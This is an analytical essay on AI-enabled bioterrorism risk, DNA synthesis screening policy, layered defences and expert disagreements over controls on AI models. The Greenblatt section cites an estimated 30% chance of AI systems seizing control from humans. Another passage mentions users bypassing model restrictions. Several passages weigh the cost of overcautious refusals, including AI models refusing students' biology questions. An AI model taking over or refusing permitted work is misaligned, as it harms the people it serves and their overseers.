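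### Access to capable AI models

The Belfer Center also wants binding rules for the most capable AI models. Developers would have to test for biological risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. A company that runs a model on its own computers, instead of publishing its parameters, can refuse requests, limit some abilities to vetted users, or withdraw the model.

American rules would also miss many developers. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that China's AI industry relies more on open models, which makes safeguards inside the models harder to enforce. Helen Toner also bases her objection to nonproliferation on the tendency of capabilities to spread. If open models catch up with controlled ones after a year, the controls have delayed access by a year, and their value depends on what society does in that time.

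### DNA synthesis screening

Someone who got dangerous advice from an AI model would still need physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check the customer, then fill, delay or refuse the order.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American screening policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal funding. According to ASPR's web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the White House released the funding rules in April 2024, and an executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace them.

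The replacement, NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains what NSTM-6 requires. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. NIST will also test the suppliers itself rather than rely on their assurances. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

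NSTM-6 is an executive policy backed by the power to withhold federal funds. A later administration can change it, and it doesn't bind laboratories, companies or individuals who receive no federal funds. A supplier with only private customers can still skip screening and undercut its competitors. NTI wants the sponsors of two screening bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, to combine them into a law covering every supplier.

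Support for such a law is broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a June letter. ChinaTalk names the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those behind it.

Some biosecurity experts welcome NSTM-6 but see weaknesses in it. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays their interviews from the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt calls NSTM-6 a worthwhile start that will make misuse harder. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it covers only newly made benchtop machines and applies only in the United States. Drew Endy of Stanford worries that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and no guarantee of funding.

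The gap in foreign DNA synthesis screening is large, since ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's synthesis providers at about 34%. ChinaTalk suggests adding screening to the agenda for US-China talks on AI. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that trade could partly close the gap, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American rules without a treaty.

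Even ambitious targets for supplier screening would leave a gap. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those passed the tests, 72% of suppliers would have effective screening. That would stop most attackers who picked a supplier at random, but a careful attacker would look for a weak one. Monrad et al. therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave would-be attackers unsure which suppliers are weak.

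### Detection, policing and attribution

Police and customs officers can sometimes intervene after an attacker has the materials but before anyone falls ill. In the United States, this seems to depend heavily on chance. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes unlicensed laboratories that operated until someone found them by accident. Border agents can seize suspicious biological material, but they have no standard procedure for identifying it. Better training and equipment would help, though much of the work of making a weapon looks like ordinary biology.

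Attribution, or working out who was responsible for an attack, comes too late to prevent that attack, but it can discourage the next one by raising the chance of punishment (c in the earlier condition for when an attacker tries). That matters most for states, which RAND expects access controls to affect least. The Belfer Center proposes building a reference library of the traces that different laboratories leave in engineered organisms, and turning a research programme for detecting such traces into a permanent service.

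Attribution is often slow. In 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later found that the victims had been in a line downwind of a military plant, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts. The government did not admit the military's role until 1992. Laboratory methods are much better now, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense concludes that the United States is "still not fully ready" to determine who was behind the next biological attack, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire.

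### Once an outbreak has begun

Resilience depends first on noticing the outbreak. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak 20 days sooner could mean finding it at 1,000 infections instead of 32,000. The Belfer Center recommends testing wastewater nationwide and using genetic sequencing that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen, because a test for known diseases could miss a new one. Its proposed trust fund would pay for monitoring between outbreaks, when governments are tempted to cut it.

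Protective equipment can work before anyone has developed a treatment. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If better masks halved transmission and better ventilation cut the rest by 40%, the average would fall to

3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

Each group of cases would then be smaller than the one before, and the outbreak would shrink. Neither measure would be enough alone. The equipment also has to be in the right place and still usable. The United States handed out much of its national stock of respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

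Vaccines take longer. The first messenger-RNA vaccine against COVID-19 won authorisation about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. To save time in the next emergency, the Belfer Center recommends developing prototype vaccines for the most worrying virus families and keeping hospitals ready to run clinical trials at all times. It also proposes a reserve of private laboratories and factories, modelled on the arrangement by which US airlines lend aircraft to the military in a crisis.

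These preparations also help against natural outbreaks, so they can be worth funding even if nobody ever attacks. They cannot guarantee that every outbreak will stay small, because a vaccine may fail, people may refuse it, or a pathogen may spread widely before anyone notices.

### How much do layers add?

The case for using many measures rests on multiplication. If three independent layers each stop 90% of the attempts that reach them, the share that gets through is

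0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. Three fairly ordinary defences seem to make an excellent one.

The calculation changes if something can defeat all three at once. Suppose that happens 2% of the time, and that the layers work independently the other 98%. The share that gets through is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098,

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as much. Nearly all of it comes from the shared failure.

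| Defences | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| One layer that stops 90% | 10% |
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers with a 2% shared failure | 2.1% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer with the same weakness | 2.0% |
| Three layers, with the shared failure cut to 1% | 1.1% |
| Three layers with a 2% shared failure, plus a fourth that does not share it | 0.2% |

A fourth layer with the same weakness as the others adds almost no protection, while one that fails for different reasons cuts the total risk by 90%. Whether the layers fail together therefore matters more than how many there are. In Righetti's AI scenario, three new independent layers would lower the chance of a deliberate epidemic over 30 years from about 27% to 0.03%. If the layers shared a weakness, the chance would be about 0.7%, which is still far below 27% but more than 20 times as high as with independent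 layers.

Shared failures can come from software. In October 2025 a study in *Science* found a flaw in programs that suppliers use to screen DNA orders. The researchers did not show that anything dangerous would have resulted, and the screening companies distributed fixes before the study appeared. But having many suppliers does not protect against a flaw in a program they share. The Hindustan Times article sensibly concludes that somebody has to pay for regular updates and check that suppliers install them.

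Checks can also share a weakness if they depend on the same institution. Under NSTM-6, NIST writes the standards, maintains the list of dangerous sequences and tests both software and suppliers, all "subject to the availability of funding", so a single budget cut could weaken several checks at once. Several checks could also fail because of who the attacker is. A trained scientist with a respectable job might look legitimate to an AI company, a DNA supplier and an employer for much the same reasons.

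Near-zero tolerance therefore requires measures that differ in who runs them and what they depend on. Respirators and clean air might add more protection than another customer check, because they work even if the attacker has a spotless record.

### Deterrence by resilience

The Belfer Center's August 2026 strategy treats these measures as parts of one system, which it calls deterrence by resilience. The centre doubts that denial and punishment are enough for biology, because more people can obtain the necessary tools and it may be hard to prove who carried out an attack. It proposes instead to make attackers doubt that an attack would spread or benefit them.

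Suppose an attacker values a successful attack at 100 units, expects a 10% chance of success and would have to spend 6 units to try. If he doesn't fear punishment, the attack is worth 10 units to him on average, so he goes ahead. Now suppose the country's monitoring and medical defences would halve the harm from a successful attack, and he values success at 50. The attack is now worth only 5 units on average, less than the 6 he would have to spend, so he gives up. If he tries anyway and succeeds, the defences still halve the harm. Resilience can therefore lower both N and H in the formula for expected harm.

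Resilience also helps meet a near-zero tolerance standard, because the aim is to prevent catastrophes and resilience can limit the harm from an attack that gets through. If doctors contain a pathogen after it infects 50 people, the attack is still a terrible crime, but it doesn't cause a pandemic.

The deterrent effect is less certain than the medical one. Defences deter only an attacker who knows about them, believes they will work, and cares about the scale of the harm. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected only 22 people, but 32,000 took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million. An attacker who wanted fear and disruption might be satisfied with that result. Good defences could also embolden a state to release a pathogen if it expected them to protect its own population.

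The Belfer Center concedes that attackers have a further advantage in biology because pathogens copy themselves, while defences are expensive and slow to organise. It therefore keeps DNA screening, research rules and controls on AI models in its strategy, even though it considers relying on prevention alone "unrealistic".

### Delays and refusals

The new research policy sets a 90-day target for completing independent reviews. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, getting it to patients 90 days later would mean about 2,500 more deaths. But few experiments lead to a treatment like that, and the policy allows the development of essential medical products and faster reviews in emergencies. The larger worry is that some studies will never happen. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that limiting carefully regulated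 research could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks.

Screening mostly inconveniences honest people, because they far outnumber attackers. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of them from would-be attackers. If a screening system flags 90% of the dangerous orders and 1% of the harmless ones, it flags nine dangerous orders and about 10,000 harmless ones. Refusing every flagged order would block more than 1,000 harmless orders for every dangerous one.

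Staff can investigate flagged orders before deciding, which spares most legitimate customers a refusal but takes money and time. Monrad and his colleagues list low cost and easy access for honest customers as one of their conditions for success. The same arithmetic applies to AI models that refuse questions about biology, but a student who is refused may have nobody to appeal to.

Rules that are too slow can also undermine security. Homeland Security Newswire's list of border threats includes legitimate researchers who ignore transport rules to avoid delays. Each violation makes it harder for officers to tell malicious smugglers from scientists trying to save time.

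The Belfer Center accepts that regulation often has compliance costs, but denies that innovation and security are competing objectives. The claim is convincing for vaccines and disease monitoring, which serve both. It is harder to accept for a banned experiment or a refused order, where someone gives up a possible benefit to make everyone else safer.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

If some technology let almost anyone destroy civilisation, even all these measures might not be enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers that possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck, and we have no way to put a ball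 back.

One of his examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, many cities would be lost. He thinks three features of the present world expose civilisation to such discoveries: governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have very varied motives. He hypothesises that, if technological development continues, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless these features change enough.

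He considers four ways out:

- restricting technological development;
- changing people's motives so that nobody wants to cause destruction;
- extremely effective preventive policing;
- effective global governance.

Bostrom doubts that stopping technological development is realistic or desirable, though he favours slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would have to work on almost everyone, which leaves policing and governance. As an example of policing, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials step in when software detects suspicious behaviour. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of its economic output.

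Bostrom argues that a vulnerable world would give people a reason to want much stronger policing and governance, which they would have to weigh against the dangers. He acknowledges that such surveillance could help a tyrant. He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and he does not recommend building this system now.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that anyone looking for overlooked benefits of stronger government should look just as hard for overlooked costs. Bryan Caplan had described the worst of those costs in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past tyrannies faced foreign rivals and eventually lost their leaders or their beliefs. A world government would have no rivals, and with good enough surveillance it might never fall. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would appear within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.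 The number is little more than intuition, but a tyranny that never fell would be irreversible in much the same sense as permanent ruin, and measures that reduce one of these dangers can increase the other.

David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that civilisation might fail even without a black ball, because its systems could become so complex and interconnected that a failure in one would spread to the rest. A worldwide surveillance network would be another such system, and anyone who took control of it could defeat every protection that relied on it.

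Engineered pathogens, as most forecasters imagine them, also probably do not meet Bostrom's conditions. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people today. The average epidemic in Righetti's model kills 2.5 million, almost 500 times fewer. A much worse pathogen might qualify, and Bostrom's argument would be stronger if many people could make one. For the epidemics in Righetti's model, Bostrom's most extreme remedy would restrict freedom far more than the estimates justify.

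Universal monitoring would also produce many false alarms. If a system wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 each year, it would flag 80,000 innocent people. In the earlier example, AI raised the number of people with both the wish and the skill to cause an epidemic to eight, so the system would flag 10,000 innocent people for each of them.

### Abrupt control

Governments can use sweeping powers without surveilling everyone, because they can restrict the companies that run the most capable AI models. ChinaTalk mentions "the Fable ban (and then un-ban)", referring to one of Anthropic's Claude models, among the events that made people take the risks of advanced AI more seriously in 2026. This passing reference isn't enough to judge whether the ban was justified or made anyone safer. But lifting the ban showed that control over hosted models can be reversed, which is an advantage over open-weight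 ones.

Reversible control can still do lasting damage. A hospital or laboratory that relies on a model could lose access overnight, and restoring it later would not undo the harm to patients in the meantime. Sudden restrictions also give officials a lot of power over individual companies, especially if nobody outside the government can examine the evidence. NSTM-6 is slower and more predictable, with requirements that take effect in stages over 340 days. An emergency may not allow that much time, but a government can decide beforehand what evidence would justify an emergency restriction, who would review it, and when it would expire.

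## Where do experts disagree, and what would they trade for lower risk?

Almost everyone in this debate wants better DNA screening and earlier warning of outbreaks. They disagree about who should be able to use the most capable AI models or read the most dangerous biological findings, and about what the rest of society should give up to keep those things from a few people.

### Amodei: sooner or later

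The best-known case for strict safeguards is Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Amodei accepts the usual explanation that attacks are rare because few people have both the skill and the wish to kill on a huge scale. But a capable AI model could give an expert's skill to a disturbed loner who lacks the expert's reasons for restraint. If enough such people have an easy way to kill millions, he writes, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

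He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as many people could carry one out, but he worries that small chances add up over millions of people and several years.

Anthropic, which Amodei runs, uses programs called classifiers to detect and block answers about biological weapons. On some models they account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. Amodei fears that rivals will drop their classifiers to save this money, so he wants legislation, beginning with transparency rules and adding narrower ones as the evidence improves. He thinks it may soon be time for a law aimed at biological weapons. Rules that held back open-weight models would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason to check his argument carefully.

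His evidence on uplift is disputable. He says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant areas. Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for novices in a laboratory trial that summer, though the trial was too small to rule out a doubling.

### How many people would try?

Amodei thinks the best objection to his view, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that the people who would gain most from AI may not want to use it to start an epidemic. An epidemic could infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Preparing one would also take months of careful work, and most of them lack the patience.

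Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* develops the same objection, arguing that even people who want to do harm usually choose the tool most likely to achieve their goal. A virus is a poor tool because nobody can time or aim it, and for almost any practical purpose a bomb or a cyberattack would be cheaper and more predictable. A commenter on Greenblatt's post about open-weight models similarly argued that terrorists rarely seem to look for the most damaging attack available, even when it would need no biology.

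Kevin Esvelt accepts much of this reasoning for governments. In the 2022 paper that proposed "delay, detect, defend", he calls pandemic agents strategically useless to states. He counts fewer than 15 powerful nations and fewer than ten rogue states that might be interested in them, and thinks all of them can be deterred. He also counts more than 1,000 extremists, who would want such an agent for blackmail and can be deterred to some extent. The last group is more than 1,000 people he calls zealots. They want mass death for its own sake, so the usual reasons for choosing another weapon don't apply to them.

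The figure of 1,000 is a rough guess, and Esvelt thinks most zealots could not do original research. Righetti looked for past cases in which someone with a science degree might have chosen an epidemic weapon and found about two in 30 years. Both figures could be right, since many people may hold murderous beliefs without acting on them.

Amodei calls attackers' lack of interest "very flimsy protection" because motives can change, ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have shown great patience, and even a very rare motive has to arise only once. This is a good argument against the view that the risk is zero. But it doesn't establish whether the first attempt is more likely to come in five years or in five hundred, and the right amount to spend on prevention depends heavily on that timing.

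### Biologists who doubt the danger

Some specialists doubt that AI would add much even for a determined attacker. Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes a reply to the economist Noah Smith from the biologist Claus Wilke, who says he has "actually computationally designed viruses" and develops AI systems for protein design as part of his job. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks names Wilke and David Bellamy among the sceptics. By his account, sceptics think designing a virus is so hard that AI won't surpass the best humans, and that anyone who wanted to produce one would need more expert help than they could get.

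He thinks this view breeds complacency, though he agrees that current tools can't invent a virus unlike anything in nature. A Stanford team used AI to design whole viruses, after removing those that infect humans from the training data. Only about 5% of the designs worked, and those closely resembled natural viruses. But an attacker would not need to surpass the best humans to alter a virus that already exists, and the tools are improving quickly. For one common task in drug design, the share of AI-designed proteins that work rose from about one in 1,000 in 2022 to about half in 2025.

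His account also weakens the case for concentrating on chatbots. The most important tools for biological design are specialised models that cost far less to build than the leading chatbots, so slowing the big AI companies might have little effect on them. But chatbots and these tools may not stay separate. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects AI agents to run the tools for users within a few years and explain the results in plain language.

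### Esvelt: delay until the defences exist

Esvelt's argument for restricting knowledge doesn't depend on chatbots being useful to attackers. In 2022 he wrote that nobody yet knew of a virus that could credibly start a new pandemic, but that well-meaning researchers were trying to identify some and publish their genomes. Once they succeeded, he wrote, thousands of people would have the skills to start one. Esvelt (2021) had told Congress that, as far as anyone knew, no one had access to such a weapon, and that its proliferation could still be delayed or prevented.

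He therefore wants a treaty against this kind of research, modelled on the bans on nuclear tests, and insurance that would make laboratories pay for the catastrophes they risk. Governments would use the time gained to install defences. The restrictions come first because guarding a discovery after publication is much harder than not making it. New laboratory techniques spread fast. He estimates that a typical advance takes about a year to reach other laboratories, five years to reach undergraduates, and 12 or 13 to reach high school students.

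Researchers have since applied similar reasoning to AI training data. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to govern certain infectious disease data as strictly as sensitive health records, because nobody can withdraw the data once it is online.

Of the people discussed here, Esvelt comes closest to stating near-zero tolerance. He writes that "we cannot tolerate a tiny chance" of such a catastrophe, and lists it alongside nuclear war and four degrees of global warming. But he doesn't have to say how much he would give up to prevent it, because he expects to give up very little. He thinks his measures would hardly affect other biologists' work and would cost a tiny fraction of defence budgets. He cites nuclear physics as a precedent, since it has operated under security rules for decades while nuclear power stations kept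 an estimated 74 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air.

The researchers Esvelt would stop might disagree with him about how much would be lost. They look for dangerous animal viruses partly to help the world prepare for natural outbreaks. If their work would have led to a vaccine in time for the next outbreak, delaying that work could lead to a great many deaths. Esvelt's case is strongest if predicting which viruses could cause outbreaks is of little use until the defences are ready.

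### Toner: control gets harder every year

Helen Toner agrees with Amodei that AI could make massively harmful attacks easier, that some people would attempt them, and that one success could be catastrophic. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must keep dangerous models out of most people's hands indefinitely.

Her reason is that the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, so a government can keep track of the few companies that can afford it, but the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls. Suppose a model that could help a novice cause an epidemic costs $100 million to train, and the cost drops by 90% a year. After three years it costs $100,000, and a government that began by watching a handful of companies has to watch anyone who can spend that much. Toner compares this to a world in which the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces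 in an ordinary plot of land were enough. Enforcement would become both more invasive and less effective.

She does support temporary limits and describes the delay before open models catch up as "precautionary friction". Better forecasts would also give society more time to prepare. She has found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two, so part of the dispute is about what "nonproliferation" means.

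The delay before a dangerous ability spreads may be too short for Toner's approach to work. In 2025 she described a lag of months or years. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put the gap between the most capable models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. The latest American rules on DNA screening will take full effect about 29 months after the executive order that called for them. If the gap is only a few months, a government moving at that speed could not finish even one defensive measure before the ability it was meant to counter had spread. Toner admits that she doesn't like society's chances if AI advances very quickly, but she still thinks preparation is a better use of effort than tighter control.

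### Narayanan and Kapoor: defend the later steps

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest case for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They first argue that an AI model often can't identify a request's purpose. The same persuasive email could be part of an advertising campaign or a fraud. Safeguards inside the model will therefore either block honest users or miss careful criminals. They accept that such safeguards add friction for casual attackers, but want the main defences at later steps, where an attacker has to do something more revealing. For biology, that means controls on materials and equipment.

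They argue that these defences work whether or not the attacker used AI, so bioterrorism is no more an "AI risk" than an internet risk. This is true of the kind of defence needed, but AI can still change how much is needed. If a screening system stops 90% of attempts and AI makes ten times as many people capable of trying, ten times as many attempts will get through. Amodei also supports screening, but as an addition to safeguards on models.

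Second, they argue that nonproliferation is brittle, partly because a flaw in one of the few approved models would affect everyone who relied on it. Their biological alternative could be brittle too. The bioengineer in War on the Rocks notes that, of everything an attacker would have to buy, only synthetic DNA points to a particular type of virus. Most of the other supplies have ordinary uses all over the world, so a policy that relied on purchasing controls would depend heavily on DNA screening.

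Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the probability estimates that support much of the case for prevention. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash because they have records of millions. Nobody has similar records for disasters caused by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the published probabilities to be personal judgements without a real foundation. They would choose policies that are useful whichever side turns out to be right, and would avoid restricting people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

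This principle protects people who would be restricted by a rule better than it protects people who would be at risk without one. Someone who might die in an epidemic could also reasonably reject a policy that made one more likely. A policymaker who declines to estimate the risk still has to choose between these two complaints.

In the newer essay, Kapoor and Narayanan note that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The government also tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping. They therefore ask anyone who wants extraordinary controls on AI to say where those controls would end, including whether the government would have to approve every new model and whether it would stop researchers from moving abroad.

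That is a fair challenge, but they acknowledge that their own programme has a serious practical weakness. Resilience needs money and cooperation from many agencies, and the American government has been bad at providing either. They predict that if the government doesn't improve, it will be forced into the more burdensome controls they oppose. Critics also think they underrate biological risks in particular. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their 2025 essay, names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

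### Greenblatt: accepting deaths to reduce a larger danger

Ryan Greenblatt takes the estimates more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but still doesn't oppose releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. In 2025, he estimated that such releases would lead to 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only well-guarded closed models had the same ability.

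The inputs he gives don't quite produce that total. He puts the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million, well above the confirmed count, and says open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Multiplying the two gives

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year.

Reaching 100,000 would take either an added chance of about 0.33% a year or an average toll of 100 million. Greenblatt says much of the risk comes from extreme events, including pandemics far worse than average and attacks that inspire further attacks. These may explain the difference, but he doesn't show the calculation.

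Other people's estimates would give a higher total. Moulange, in *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, puts the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2%. At 30 million deaths per pandemic, that would be 300,000 to 600,000 expected deaths. However, his figure covers pandemics enabled by any AI model, open or closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey gave a median of only 0.3% for large human-caused outbreaks of every kind.

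Greenblatt is willing to consider accepting these deaths because he thinks AI could kill far more people. He puts the chance that AI systems will take control from humans at roughly 30%. His expected death toll from AI is perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people, mostly from such a takeover. Open models let researchers outside the big companies study how AI systems work and make them safer, and they show the public what AI can do. At his estimated rate, biological attacks would kill one million people in ten years. Open models would save that many lives if they reduced the expected deaths from AI by just one part in 1,600.

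The trade looks much worse with a lower estimate of the danger from AI. If AI were expected to kill 0.1% of humanity instead of 20%, open models would have to remove an eighth of that danger to offset the same million deaths. The benefit to safety research is also doubtful. A commenter objected that safety researchers do most of their work on small models and hardly use the largest open ones. Greenblatt agreed there was a substantial chance that further open models would basically not matter.

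This uncertainty is why he won't campaign for release, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He thinks a company that released such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively, and would like an impartial, legitimate body to decide. He also thinks people who mainly fear an AI takeover shouldn't campaign against release, partly because they would lose political support. But he wants companies to remove virology from the training data of open models and to press for better DNA screening. He would probably turn against open release once models could speed up AI research by about half, or copy themselves and survive without human help.

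### Restrictions that track irreversibility

The 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes a compromise between broad access and permanent control. Restrictions would depend on how dangerous a model has proved to be and whether its developer could later withdraw it. Publishing a model's parameters would therefore have to pass a stricter test than offering access through a service, and defenders would get access before the public. The writer would begin with controls on physical materials, which work however capable the models become.

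This at least partly answers Kapoor and Narayanan's question about where controls would end. Restrictions would need evidence, and the strictest would apply only to irreversible decisions. Someone would still have to judge whether a model was dangerous before its release, when the evidence is weakest. Developers have already had to treat several models as dangerous because their tests couldn't rule out the possibility.

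The writer also warns that if a company withholds a model from the public but keeps using it internally, outsiders cannot examine it and the company pulls further ahead. Any model too dangerous to share may therefore also be too dangerous for its developer to use freely. The writer adds that publishing parameters may spread power less than supporters hope, because few people can afford the computers needed to run a large model at a useful scale.

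Even reversible controls can be clumsy. According to the writer, the American government used export controls against Claude Fable and Claude Mythos after concerns that users could bypass a model's restrictions. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which customers were American, so it had to restrict everyone. The writer expects a stronger reaction if officials fear a biological attack, and wants clear rules in place before then.

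### What 272 researchers expect

Individual thinkers' positions don't show how common their fears are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, consulted 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts worked anonymously, saw one another's reasons between rounds and could change their answers. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert estimated severity only for those within their expertise.

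The survey's 12% estimate for the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks assumes "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions. With no new precautions specific to AI, the average estimate was 21% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). On average, the experts expected the pragmatic precautions to cut the risk by a little under half.

Those percentages depend on an unusually broad definition of catastrophe. It covers more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as well as civilisation-scale harm that is hard to measure, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. At the $8.75 million a life that Righetti uses, $100 billion equals about 11,400 deaths, so one expert could have been imagining a disaster almost 90 times as bad as another's. The survey gives no separate figure for engineered pathogens.

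A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, roughly 15 times the Forecasting Research Institute's median for human-caused epidemics. Different definitions could explain much of that gap. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a far stricter standard, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They describe their own percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The experts may also have imagined different precautions, because the survey deliberately left "pragmatic" vague.

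Surveys about catastrophe can also give a narrow picture of the field. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) think a few powerful voices dominate the public debate about AI and tend to emphasise extreme promises and threats. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether that debate represents researchers' views.

The panel of 272 mostly sided with Amodei on who should act, giving the greatest responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments. Saeri and colleagues argue that action by the businesses and people who use a model would come too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst harms. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, put the main defences outside the model because they think its developer knows too little about how people will use it.

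### Five questions behind the dispute

The experts were not asked in the survey what they would give up for a lower risk. The answer probably depends on the five questions in the table, and people can agree on some and disagree on others. Esvelt and Amodei both want to restrict dangerous knowledge, for example, but Esvelt is much more hopeful about defence. He thinks respirators and germicidal lights could protect whole countries, while Amodei expects a pathogen to spread faster than people can organise a response.

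| Question | Reasons for tighter control | Reasons for lighter control | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people would attack? | Esvelt counts more than 1,000 zealots who can't be deterred, and Amodei notes that one is enough | Second Thoughts argues that other weapons suit almost every aim better | Fuller records of failed and abandoned plots |
| How much does AI help them? | Amodei thinks models may already have doubled or tripled the chance of success by mid-2025 | Wilke and other biologists doubt that AI adds much | Larger laboratory trials with current models |
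| How strong are the physical barriers? | Tens of thousands of workers have the practical skills, according to War on the Rocks | Narayanan and Kapoor think controls on materials and equipment work with or without AI | Realistic tests of screening, and data on the spread of automated laboratories |
| Can defences arrive in time? | Amodei expects much of the damage to come before any response | Toner thinks a limited delay can give society time to prepare | The time each defence takes to build, compared with the time open models take to catch up |
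| What would control cost? | Esvelt expects almost no loss to useful science, and Amodei puts classifiers at up to about 5% of running costs | Toner fears a loss of freedom, and Greenblatt a loss of safety research | Counts of legitimate work that controls delay or block |
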